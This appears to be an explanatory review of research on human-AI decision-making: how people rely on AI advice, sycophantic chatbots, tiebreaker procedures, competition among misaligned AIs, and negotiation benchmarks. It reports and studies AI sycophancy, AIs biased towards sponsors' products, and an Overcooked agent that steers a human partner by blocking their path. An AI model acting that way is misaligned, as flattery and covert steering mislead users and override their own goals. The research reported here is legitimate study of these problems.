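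In the second experiment, 466 people saw the AI's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, before the unsure cases. Accuracy now clearly affected reliance, and earlier agreement had no significant effect. When the AI was accurate, people seemed to rely on it slightly less if it had agreed with them more, though this could be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate AI began to doubt themselves.

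In the third experiment, again without feedback, reliance also depended on which cases people and the AI agreed on, which the single number r does not capture. Contradicting people on cases they were confident about reduced their reliance on the AI if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they were confident about, but not if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about.

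In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) instead varied how often the AI agreed with people on difficult cases. Their 493 participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and the AI agreed with them on 1, 5 or 9 of 10 difficult cases. Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the AI. The few effects appeared only when participants didn't learn the outcomes, and they were often largest when the AI agreed on 5 cases. This doesn't directly contradict the rule, which concerns cases where people are confident. But without feedback, agreement made people more confident in their own predictions. In Amin and colleagues' model, that would move some cases above the threshold where people stop listening to the AI.

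The best evidence against a strict version of the rule comes from Mahmood and colleagues, who tested their AI with 130 real people on the dog and object images. People were right 75% of the time with the complementary AI and 68% with the standard one. The equivalent gap in Amin and colleagues' simulation was less than 1 percentage point, although the models were not identical.

On the half of the images where people tend to be more confident, the complementary AI was right only 64% of the time, compared with 85% for the standard AI. It must have made many mistakes that people could easily spot. If those mistakes made people distrust the AI, they should have followed it less on the harder half.

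The published figures let you estimate how often people followed each AI. On the harder images, people alone were right 47% of the time. The standard AI was right on 61% and its team on 57%, which implies that people followed it about 71% of the time. The complementary AI was right on 70% and its team on 65%, which implies about 78%. These estimates are rough, because the figure for people alone comes from different images, and people may have followed good advice more often than bad. But they show no sign that people followed the complementary AI less because of its obvious errors.

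### When people learn from accuracy

In the three-AI example, the middle AI wins only if trust comes from agreement. Suppose people learn instead how often the AI is right on the unsure cases, and follow it at that rate. An AI with 20% error then has a reliance of 80%:

| Agreement | AI's error | Team's error if trust follows agreement | Team's error if trust follows accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 32% | 26% |
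| 80% | 25% | 30% | 31% |
| 90% | 40% | 41% | 44% |

Now the most accurate AI is best, and the team does steadily worse as agreement rises. This can happen even if people still use agreement as a guide. If reliance is a weighted average of agreement and accuracy, the first AI overtakes the second once accuracy has a weight of about 28%.

Feedback would also remove the reward for copying people's mistakes. Suppose a person is right on 90% of the cases they feel confident about, and two AIs each err on 25% of the cases the person is unsure about. One AI copies all the person's confident answers, and the other is always right on those cases. If the person trusts each AI according to how often it agrees with them, the team with the copier errs on 25% of the unsure cases, and the team with the other AI errs on 27.5%. If the person trusts each AI according to its accuracy on the confident cases,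 the two teams' error rates swap.

A limited model could still face a conflict, because if people judge it by its accuracy on easy cases, it can't completely ignore those cases to specialise in hard ones. But there is no longer any reason for it to agree with people when they are wrong.

People can learn to judge an AI by its accuracy when they get feedback on its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with chatbots that were either always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the accurate chatbot no more often than the inaccurate one (38% versus 48%). *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people with immediate feedback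 could also learn to correct for an AI whose stated confidence was misleading, including one that was less accurate when it sounded more sure.

Jones and colleagues also provide some evidence that confident people don't always ignore advice. They drew the early questions from those each participant had answered with high confidence, and participants still tended to rely heavily on the chatbots in those conversations.

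However, people learn only partly from feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people were told after every case whether the AI had been right. Participants then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future, and 67.3% of the time their estimate stayed the same. Some may have changed their minds by too little to report. When estimates did change, they changed on average by about as much as the statistical benchmark.

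People in many jobs get little feedback to learn from. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people an AI's recommendation about whether someone was over or under 21, without telling them the true answer. How they updated their beliefs depended on their own confidence and on whether the advice confirmed what they already thought, and they showed no overall sign of learning. Lu and Yin give the example of college admissions, where evaluators never find out how rejected applicants would have done. If evaluators judge an AI by how often it agrees with their confident decisions, they may rely too much on a model that shares their biases and too little on one that could correct them.

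## Do people decide better when an AI agrees with them?

An AI that mostly takes people's side can still help them decide. In an experiment with about 1,500 people, participants made slightly more accurate decisions after chatting with such an AI than with no AI. The improvement probably came from the facts and objections in its replies, because an even more supportive version did not help people more.

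An AI may agree with someone because it has reached the same conclusion or because it is deferring to them. An AI is sycophantic when it affirms a user's view whether or not that view is warranted. Sycophancy is hard to spot in a single conversation, since the user may well be right. It is easier to see when people with opposite views ask the same question. If a chatbot praises savings accounts to someone who leans towards saving, and shares to someone who leans towards investing, it is basing its answer on what the user already thinks.

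### A chatbot that takes the user's side

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each participant 10 tasks from a set of 30. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's preferences, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much money to send to a stranger.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, they were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, talk to a baseline chatbot, or talk to a more sycophantic one. The conversations lasted about three minutes, and the suggested opening message included the person's leaning. Both chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one also had to help people feel confident in their leaning.

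The experiment therefore varied how much the AI supported people's judgements, while the goal of each task stayed the same. To measure this support, Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model list the points each chatbot raised for and against the person's leaning. On average, 62% of the baseline chatbot's points were supportive, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. The baseline was fairly typical of AI models. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every one gave more supporting than opposing points overall.

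The table compares each chatbot with no chat, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Confidence, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Confidence, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap between people who leaned opposite ways | −0.21 | −0.04 |

The accuracy gain of 0.12 standard deviations is real but small. If people's estimates of a tax bill had a standard deviation of $1,000, a gain of this size would bring the average estimate about $120 closer to the correct figure. The gain comes from only seven of the 30 tasks, because the others had no objectively correct answer.

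It is less clear whether the extra sycophancy reduced accuracy. The more sycophantic chatbot's effect on error was not significant in the analysis shown here, but in a simpler analysis the improvement was 0.10, close to the baseline chatbot's. On tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot made people significantly more confident than the baseline did.

### Why opposing groups moved closer together

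Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result in the bottom row of the table, and most were wrong. 82.3% of them expected a sycophantic AI to widen the gap between people who start on opposite sides. Many researchers worry that such an AI will push people further in whatever direction they already lean.

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups' choices by roughly a fifth. Without a chat, the groups were about one standard deviation apart, and the chatbot moved each about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be convincing. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for coffee, showed even marginal evidence of widening.

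Convergence does not necessarily mean better decisions. If a generous person and a frugal one both move towards the middle when they share money with a stranger, neither has corrected a mistake. But the convergence does show that the AI did not simply reinforce what people already wanted to do.

Two conversations show how this can happen. One participant was leaning towards signing up for many paid counting jobs. The baseline chatbot pointed out that more jobs would bring in more money, but that repetitive counting can be tiring and it would be safer not to overcommit. The participant signed up for 10. Another participant, who was leaning towards fewer jobs, told the more sycophantic chatbot that the work seemed tedious. The chatbot praised the decision and raised no opposing points, and the participant signed up for 4.

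Across the baseline conversations, the groups converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing points or stated more checkable facts. On tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The groups did not converge more after longer chats, so extra time to think is probably not the explanation. Supportive comments also did not seem to make people more willing to accept objections. These are correlations within one experiment, but they all suggest that people were learning something from the replies.

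### Learning from an AI that usually agrees

An AI biased towards agreement can still be useful if it sometimes disagrees for good reason. Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and an AI working independently would be right on 80, but the AI repeats the person's answer on a random half of the questions. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the AI will contradict the person on about 19 questions and be right on 12 of them. A person who switches to the AI's answer whenever they disagree gains 12 correct answers and loses 7, for a total of 75.

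This AI agrees with the person 81% of the time but still improves their results. The total would stay at 70 if the AI echoed the person on every question and rise to 80 if it never did, so sycophancy reduces how much the AI helps.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a similar explanation. In their model, people who know how sycophantic an AI tends to be can discount its support and still learn from what it tells them. Those who underestimate its sycophancy trust its support too much. Consistent with this, they found that the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among those who used it less. But the two groups may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that experience taught people to discount flattery.

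More supportive replies weakened the convergence. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between the groups' choices was about the same as with no chat at all. Although their choices did not move further apart, people became more confident that the right decision lay on the side they had favoured from the start. An experiment that recorded only choices would have missed this increase in confidence.

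The chatbot gave people information as well as support, so comparing it with no chat doesn't isolate the effect of support. Comparing the two chatbots is a better test, and it shows no benefit to decisions from more support. The experiment had no neutral or critical chatbot, so it cannot show whether people would have decided even better with an AI that was less supportive than usual.

### Feeling understood is a different outcome

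*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) measured people's experience rather than the quality of their decisions. In one of its studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more cared for, more validated and more certain about what to do next, but they did not report getting significantly more practical advice or new perspectives.

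In another study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which. More than half (54.6%) most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. They were more likely to say they chose it because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

People in the economic experiment, by contrast, rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline. One possible reason is that someone with a tax problem mainly wants the answer, while someone with a painful family problem also wants sympathy. Another is that the baseline chatbot was already supportive enough.

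Support may also affect how readily people act on advice. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people reported stronger intentions to follow the sycophantic AI's advice than the neutral AI's. The study did not establish whether that advice was good.

### When the AI is right and people ignore it

An AI's objections can help people only if they are willing to listen, and often they are not. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements that 1,229 people made with and without AI advice. Doctors examined skin lesions and colonoscopy videos, while other participants assessed product reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes or the chance that an offender would be rearrested.

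The person's own judgement differed from the AI's in about 33% of cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed and was right, but people adopted its answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13% of all cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

Out of 100 cases, advice would correct about 7 mistakes and introduce about 3, which is a useful gain. People's caution would protect them from most of the AI's errors, but it would also make them miss another 14 chances to correct their own.

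The 34% figure is partly an estimate. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to compare the two groups to infer how many people had changed their minds. They also counted adoption as zero when people seemed to move away from the AI's answer, or when nobody in the group without advice had disagreed with it.

### Letting a second person break the tie

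Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, decides. This way, nobody has to admit to a mistake or work out whether to trust the AI.

Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all their mistakes are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

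h × a + h² × (1 − a) + h × (1 − h) × a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the final decision is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than any of them alone.

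In the reanalysis, the second person resolved disagreements quite differently from a person who saw the AI's advice:

| Who makes the final decision | Decision is right when the AI is right and the first person is wrong | Decision is right when the AI is wrong and the first person is right |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without advice | 71% | 47% |

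The second person was about twice as likely to side with the AI when it was right, but much less likely to reject it when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, the gains outweighed the losses. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

This average includes a large loss in accuracy when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. When the AI was right, the procedure was about 10 points more accurate than advice. A hospital might reasonably reject that tradeoff if the AI's mistakes tend to be the most dangerous ones, such as missed cancers.

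The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong, which also shows that people and AI share some mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the two rates would be about equal. A misleading photograph, for example, can fool both a doctor and an AI even if neither knows what the other has decided.

The procedure also works well only if people are reasonably good at the task. In the hotel-review dataset, people spotted fake reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. The formula predicts only about 70% for the combination, so it would be better to use the AI alone. Across all 16 conditions with explanations, the tiebreaker was more accurate than advice with an explanation in 11 and about equal in 2. Advice with an explanation was more accurate in the other 3, all from the hotel-review dataset.

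Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing judgements that people had already made, rather than testing it in a live trial. The comparison is also uneven, because the procedure can call on two people while the person with advice decides alone. Some of the procedure's advantage may therefore come from having another opinion rather than from keeping the judgements separate. A fairer test would let the person with advice consult a colleague too.

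The procedure needed a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It makes the most sense where that person is skilled. When the tiebreaker was among the most accurate third of participants, the procedure beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice.

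### When nurses followed misleading predictions

People are sometimes more willing to follow an AI. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers report that clinical staff in their test could follow an AI even when they would have judged the case easily without help.

The participants, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked either without AI or with an AI that gave them a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant data, or both. The cases were chosen to include some where the AI's predictions were good and some where they were badly misleading. This method, called joint activity testing, measures how people perform with an AI both when it succeeds and when it fails.

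Participants were scored on how well they distinguished emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

For example, suppose that, without AI, participants give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a difference of 4 points. The best predictions would widen that difference to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. The most misleading ones would shrink it to 0.2 points at best. At worst, the difference would fall by more than 100%, meaning that participants would be more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

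The AI did poorly on some cases that participants handled well on their own, so in principle their strengths were complementary. But participants made errors on these cases too once they saw a misleading prediction. AI Frontiers reports that they did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

These figures describe the AI at its best and worst, so they do not show whether it would help or harm on an ordinary shift. Nearly all the participants were students, although the researchers say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

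Timing may explain why these participants followed bad advice when people in the ten datasets mostly resisted it. In several of those datasets, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and may have been reluctant to abandon it. The clinical participants saw the prediction while they were still forming a view. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two sets of studies, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

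### What agreement tells a user

When a nurse adopts an AI's misleading prediction, their agreement is no evidence that the patient is safe, because the nurse has only repeated the AI's judgement. The same problem arises when a sycophantic chatbot repeats a user's opinion.

Take the person who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the AI that would be right on 80%. When they agree, the chance that they are right depends on how often the AI is echoing the person:

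| Share of questions on which the AI echoes the person | How often they agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 90% |
| Half | 81% | 78% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

If the AI never echoes the person out of sycophancy, its agreement should raise their confidence from 70% to 90%. The more often it echoes them, the smaller this increase should be, and if it always does, its agreement should not change their confidence.

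Even an independent AI's agreement doesn't make a person more likely to be right if the AI is unreliable. If the AI were right only half the time, its agreement would leave the person's chance of being right at 70%, and if it were right 40% of the time, that chance would fall to 61%. On questions with many possible answers, two independent judges are less likely to reach the same wrong answer by chance, so their agreement is usually stronger evidence that they are right.

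Even so, people can give too much weight to an AI agreeing with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI partners. On some questions, the players agreed on a first guess, then saw both AIs' answers and chose a final answer. Overall, their first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

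When the players' first guess was wrong and one of the AIs shared it, they failed to adopt a correct answer from another AI 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. They seem to have treated the matching answer as confirmation and dismissed the correct one. This does not show that trusting a match was a bad policy, because the 64.5% figure covers only questions where the first guess was wrong, and the same habit would have helped them on questions where it was right.

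A user can learn more from an AI's agreement by settling on their own answer first and not revealing it until the AI has answered. In the economic experiment, by contrast, the suggested opening message revealed which way the person was leaning. Withholding the answer gives the AI less to echo, but both can still make the same mistakes independently.

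## Can partners with different goals still reach a good result?

A person and an AI who check each other's answers normally both want the right one, but an AI can also have a different goal, such as selling the person something they don't need. Different goals usually make joint work worse. In theory, though, a person can do almost as well with several misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI, if the AIs' goals differ in the right way and each pursues its own goal.

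There is little direct evidence about people, partly because researchers have seldom looked for it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that most research on trust in teams and AI assumes a shared goal, although goals may diverge in fast-changing, adversarial settings.

### When one player can gain at the others' expense

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Suppose four players each have $10, which they can keep or put into a shared pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone pays in, each player ends up with $20. If one player holds back, the other three end up with $15 each and the one who held back has $25, so the group's total falls from $80 to $70. A player always gains $5 by holding back, but if all four do it, they end up with only $10 each.

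*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a repeated game played by groups of three people and one bot. The bot always cooperated, cooperated conditionally, or free-rode. The researchers presented it as a human to some groups and as an AI to others. Among the 236 participants, cooperation depended mainly on how group members responded to one another and on habit, and did not differ significantly between groups told the bot was a human and groups told it was an AI.

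An AI that always cooperates may not be the best partner in such games. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played games with a selfish, cooperative or fair AI agent, which they could talk to first. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as they do with other people, even though these agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate. One possible reason is that people feel free to exploit a partner who will cooperate whatever they do.

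Conflicting motives can also damage trust in cooperative players. *Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams* summarises an online game in which selfish actions drained a shared resource. Teams that started with aligned motives kept cooperating, while trust and cooperation fluctuated in misaligned teams. If the misalignment lasted, even the cooperative players ended up with low trust ratings. The summary does not give the size of these effects.

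### Measuring conflict issue by issue

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for how much the goals in a group conflict. It is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals on a particular issue. If any two different goals are completely incompatible,

score = pairs with different goals / all pairs

Ten agents make 45 pairs. If the agents are split five to five between two conflicting goals, 25 of the 45 pairs conflict and the misalignment score is 0.56. If nine agree and one dissents, 9 pairs conflict and the score is 0.2. Misalignment is highest when agents are spread evenly across the goals. In a very large group, the maximum score is about 0.5 with two goals and 0.75 with four.

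Goals can also conflict partially, and an issue may matter more to one agent than to another. Kierans and colleagues therefore give each pair a conflict value c between 0 and 1, and each agent a weight w for how much it cares about the issue. A pair contributes

c × √(w₁ × w₂)

One example involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer buys groceries, their goals are roughly compatible, and the average misalignment over the three pairs is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, while the recommender is designed to make the bill as large as possible. The misalignment for that pair is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1), or 0.70, and the average rises to 0.42. The recommender is therefore fairly well aligned with the customer on groceries but badly aligned on household goods.

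Averaging across issues can hide the conflict that matters most. Another example gives a self-driving car and a pedestrian weights for eight kinds of traffic event. If they disagree completely about how to avoid each event, the score is 0.70 for hitting the pedestrian but only 0.21 overall, because the pedestrian cares little about most of the other events.

Kierans and colleagues chose the conflict values in the shopping example by hand. In an article that Stuff republished, the developers of the score acknowledge that surveys can reveal what people value, but that the goals of AI agents are much harder to learn. The score measures only how far goals conflict, not how well things turn out, and a user can benefit from conflict between AIs. It also leaves out differences in power and any benefit that one agent's goal might bring to another.

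### How competition can protect the user

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI prefers better treatments but also favours drugs made by the company that sponsors it, so none has the same goals as the doctor. But each drug has only one maker, so if all the companies take part, their biases cancel out on average. More disagreement among the AIs about whose drug to prescribe would raise their misalignment scores, but this disagreement protects the doctor.

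Their condition is that some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's goal. Let U₁ to Uₖ be the values that k AIs place on an outcome, and u its value to the user. For every possible outcome,

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. The set of all mixes with such weights is the convex hull of the AIs' goals. The constant c shifts all values equally, and ε is the largest error allowed.

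Suppose a user gives quality and speed a weight of 0.5 each. One AI weights them 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.2 and 0.8. A mix of 3/7 of the first and 4/7 of the second recovers the user's weight on quality:

3/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.2 = 0.5

The weight on speed is then also 0.5. If the second AI instead put 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on speed, every mix would put at least 0.7 on quality, so none would match the user's weights.

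In the game that Collina and colleagues analyse, each provider first fixes how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a company releases a trained model. The user learns how the AIs behave, consults them and acts. Each provider's score is the value it places on her action, even if she ignored its AI. The researchers study Nash equilibria, in which no provider would gain by changing its own AI while the others stay the same.

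The invented plans below show how this works. The user needs advice to carry out any of them, and she chooses the AI that serves her best.

| Plan (quality, speed) | User 0.5/0.5 | AI 0.9/0.1 | AI 0.2/0.8 | AI 0.7/0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.8, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Careful (1.0, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Quick (0.4, 1.0) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

When the two AIs have weights of 0.9/0.1 and 0.2/0.8, only the balanced plan can last. If the user is about to follow the careful plan, the second AI can raise its own value from 0.52 to 0.80 by offering the balanced plan, which she prefers. If she is about to follow the quick plan, the first AI also gains by offering the balanced one. When the weights are 0.9/0.1 and 0.7/0.3, however, both AIs prefer the careful plan to the balanced one. Neither gains by offering the user anything better, so she can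 be stuck at 0.70.

The proof generalises this argument. In equilibrium, no AI would gain by switching to the advice that a perfectly aligned AI would give. Each AI therefore values the current outcome at least as highly as the one that aligned advice would bring, and so does any weighted mix of them. If one mix matches the user's goal exactly, she must also be doing at least as well as she would with the aligned AI. If the match is off by up to ε, the error can enter once for each of the two outcomes:

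user's result ≥ result with a perfectly aligned AI − 2ε

With the second pair of AIs, the closest mix is the 0.7/0.3 AI alone, which can misjudge an outcome by 0.2. The theorem allows a loss of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the user loses only 0.1 in this example.

The weights must exist, but nobody has to know them. If the user consults all the AIs at once, the theorem also requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best action. That condition isn't needed if she instead evaluates them all and then picks one.

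### What breaks the guarantee

Combining different AIs does not remove a bias they all share. If every medical AI favours drugs over exercise, competition between drug companies will not correct that bias. The biases also do not cancel out if one company has no AI in the market.

Developers might instead all aim for the user's goal and miss in random directions. Collina and colleagues show that a large enough collection of such AIs would probably average out close to the target. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible situations, their formula requires 415 AIs for a 95% chance that the simple average is never off by more than 0.1. The formula is conservative, and a well-chosen mix may need far fewer. But it assumes the errors are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data by similar methods.

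The result can also fail if providers cooperate, because the model doesn't include payments between them. In the example, moving from the balanced plan to the careful one gives the quality-minded AI 0.14 points more and the speed-minded AI 0.28 points less. Suppose a full point is worth $100 to the first AI's provider but only $30 to the second's. The first provider gains $14 and the second loses $8.40, so if the first paid the second $10 not to offer the balanced plan, both would be better off and the user would be worse off.

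The AIs must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets advice from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's payoff is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two advisers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the convex-hull condition holds exactly.

If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer truthfully reports every innocent defendant as innocent, but says the same about half of the guilty ones. The judge then acquits everyone reported as innocent and gets 5/3 on average instead of 2. Convicting everyone without any advice would also give the judge 5/3. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing could double their own payoff by revealing the truth. Collecting opinions from AIs with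 opposite biases is therefore not enough.

The theorem also assumes a capable user, who knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. The nursing students who followed misleading predictions would have struggled to do this. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium may be too hard for real participants to compute.

### Does the condition hold in practice?

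Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person better than any single AI does. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for the AIs. The best weighted mix had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's. In a similar test with real people's average film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on how they restricted the weights. A simple average did worse than the best single AI on the films, so the improvement there depended on how the AIs were weighted.

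They also compared nine language models with individual respondents to American opinion surveys. The best mix again came closer to people's answers than the best single model.

These results support the idea that a varied set of AIs can cover a person's goals better than any one of them. But they measure average error, while ε in the theorem is the largest error over all outcomes. A mix with a low average error could still be badly wrong about one film.

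A second set of tests simulated the game in which the user picks one of up to six AIs. Tables of numbers stood in for the chatbots and people. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second AI brought a large improvement.

The user's results also improved roughly linearly as ε decreased. The goal alignment of the best available mix of AIs therefore predicted the outcome in these simulations, and a user could do well even if each AI was a poor match on its own.

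### Holding firm or making a deal

When a person has only one partner, no competitor can offer a better plan, so the two have to negotiate. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, a set of 240 teamwork tests that includes 30 conflict tasks. In these tasks, the researchers tell the AI to seek the highest combined score for both sides, while a scripted teammate demands a particular split, tries to make the AI feel guilty, and threatens to leave.

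In one task, two groups going camping divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 represented the group that valued firewood most, while the other group valued water most. Claude asked about the other group's needs and found the best split, but accepted a worse one when the other group's leader threatened to walk away.

| Outcome | Claude's group | Other group | Total |
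|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's proposal | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| The leader's demand | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| No deal | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The leader's demand was worse for both groups, including the leader's own.

This pattern was common among the five frontier models, the flagship systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, they found the best split every time. With an ordinary teammate, they found it 84% of the time and accepted a weaker offer 6% of the time. Under pressure, they still asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs, but they accepted the weaker offer in 81% and met all the criteria for success in only 14%. Even so, their deals averaged 95% of the best possible total.

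Whether this is good or bad teamwork depends on the scoring rule. The benchmark gives 1 point for full success, half a point for holding firm without it, and nothing for giving in. An AI that refuses a decent offer and ends up with no deal can therefore score higher than one that accepts. Wu and colleagues also calculated the share of the best joint total that each model achieved, counting no deal as zero. The two measures gave very different results:

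| Model | Conflict score | Share of best joint total |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 53% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8% | 90% |

Among the 18 models compared, Nemotron had the highest conflict score but the lowest joint total. More capable models tended to have higher joint totals (a correlation of +0.52). The correlation between capability and the benchmark's own conflict score was −0.34, which could be chance.

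In the camping task, Claude could safely have held firm, because the leader was scripted to accept the better split if Claude repeated it. A real person might have left. If the chance of that is p, holding firm is worth 39 − 29p on average and giving in is worth 37, so holding firm is better only if p is below about 7%. Giving in to a credible threat would have been sensible, but Claude should still have pointed out that its own proposal gave both sides more.

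Joint value also doesn't show which side bears a loss. In another camping task, the teammate demanded a split worth 40 points in total, when the best split was worth 42. The total would have fallen by only 5%, but the AI's side would have received 10 points instead of 15. Gemini 4 Argon refused and got the best split. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate for them may care more about losing a third of their own points than about a 5% drop in the total.

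All the teammates who applied pressure followed scripts, so the benchmark tests how these models respond to a difficult partner, not how well they would work with people. Its measure of joint value is still the more relevant one for judging whether partners with different goals can reach a good result, and most of these deals were good by that measure.

### When partners want the same thing but know different facts

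Some apparent conflicts of goals are differences in information that sharing the facts would settle. Partners have different goals if they would still rank the outcomes differently once both knew all the facts. The camping leader's demand came partly from a difference in information, since a leader who cared only about the group's points should have preferred Claude's split.

A partner who doesn't know how points are scored can easily seem to have a different goal. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) changed the scoring in the cooking game Overcooked so that teams earned double points for some soups. One version doubled the points for soups that the human delivered, and the other for soups made only with tomatoes. They trained the AI for the new scoring but didn't tell the human players about it. In the tomato version,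 a player who kept fetching onions seemed to be working against the AI, although both were trying to score points.

The AI learned to steer its partner from recordings of people playing together, although none showed anyone doing this successfully for the new tasks. Some players in the recordings put a plate on the counter, and others picked up a nearby plate. By combining these behaviours, the AI learned to get its partner to serve the soup by leaving a plate beside them. In the tomato version, a later form of the AI, which also estimated its partner's strategy, kept blocking the way to the onions until the person stopped going for them.

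According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with the steering AI averaged 220 points when the human's deliveries earned the bonus, about 50% more than teams with the next best training method. In the tomato version they averaged 165, about twice the other teams' average. The partners did well even though only one of them knew what was worth most.

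If the game had included a chat window, the AI could have told people about the bonus. Someone who still preferred onion soup after hearing about it would have had a different goal, and steering them towards tomatoes would have overridden that goal. The AI's method would have worked on that person in much the same way, because it relied on predicting what people would do, whether or not they would approve. Micah Carroll, who led the earlier Overcooked study but took no part in this one, told Science News Explores that blocking a player's path may be fine in a game, but an AI that blocked people's access to places or information could be dangerous even if its aim was good.

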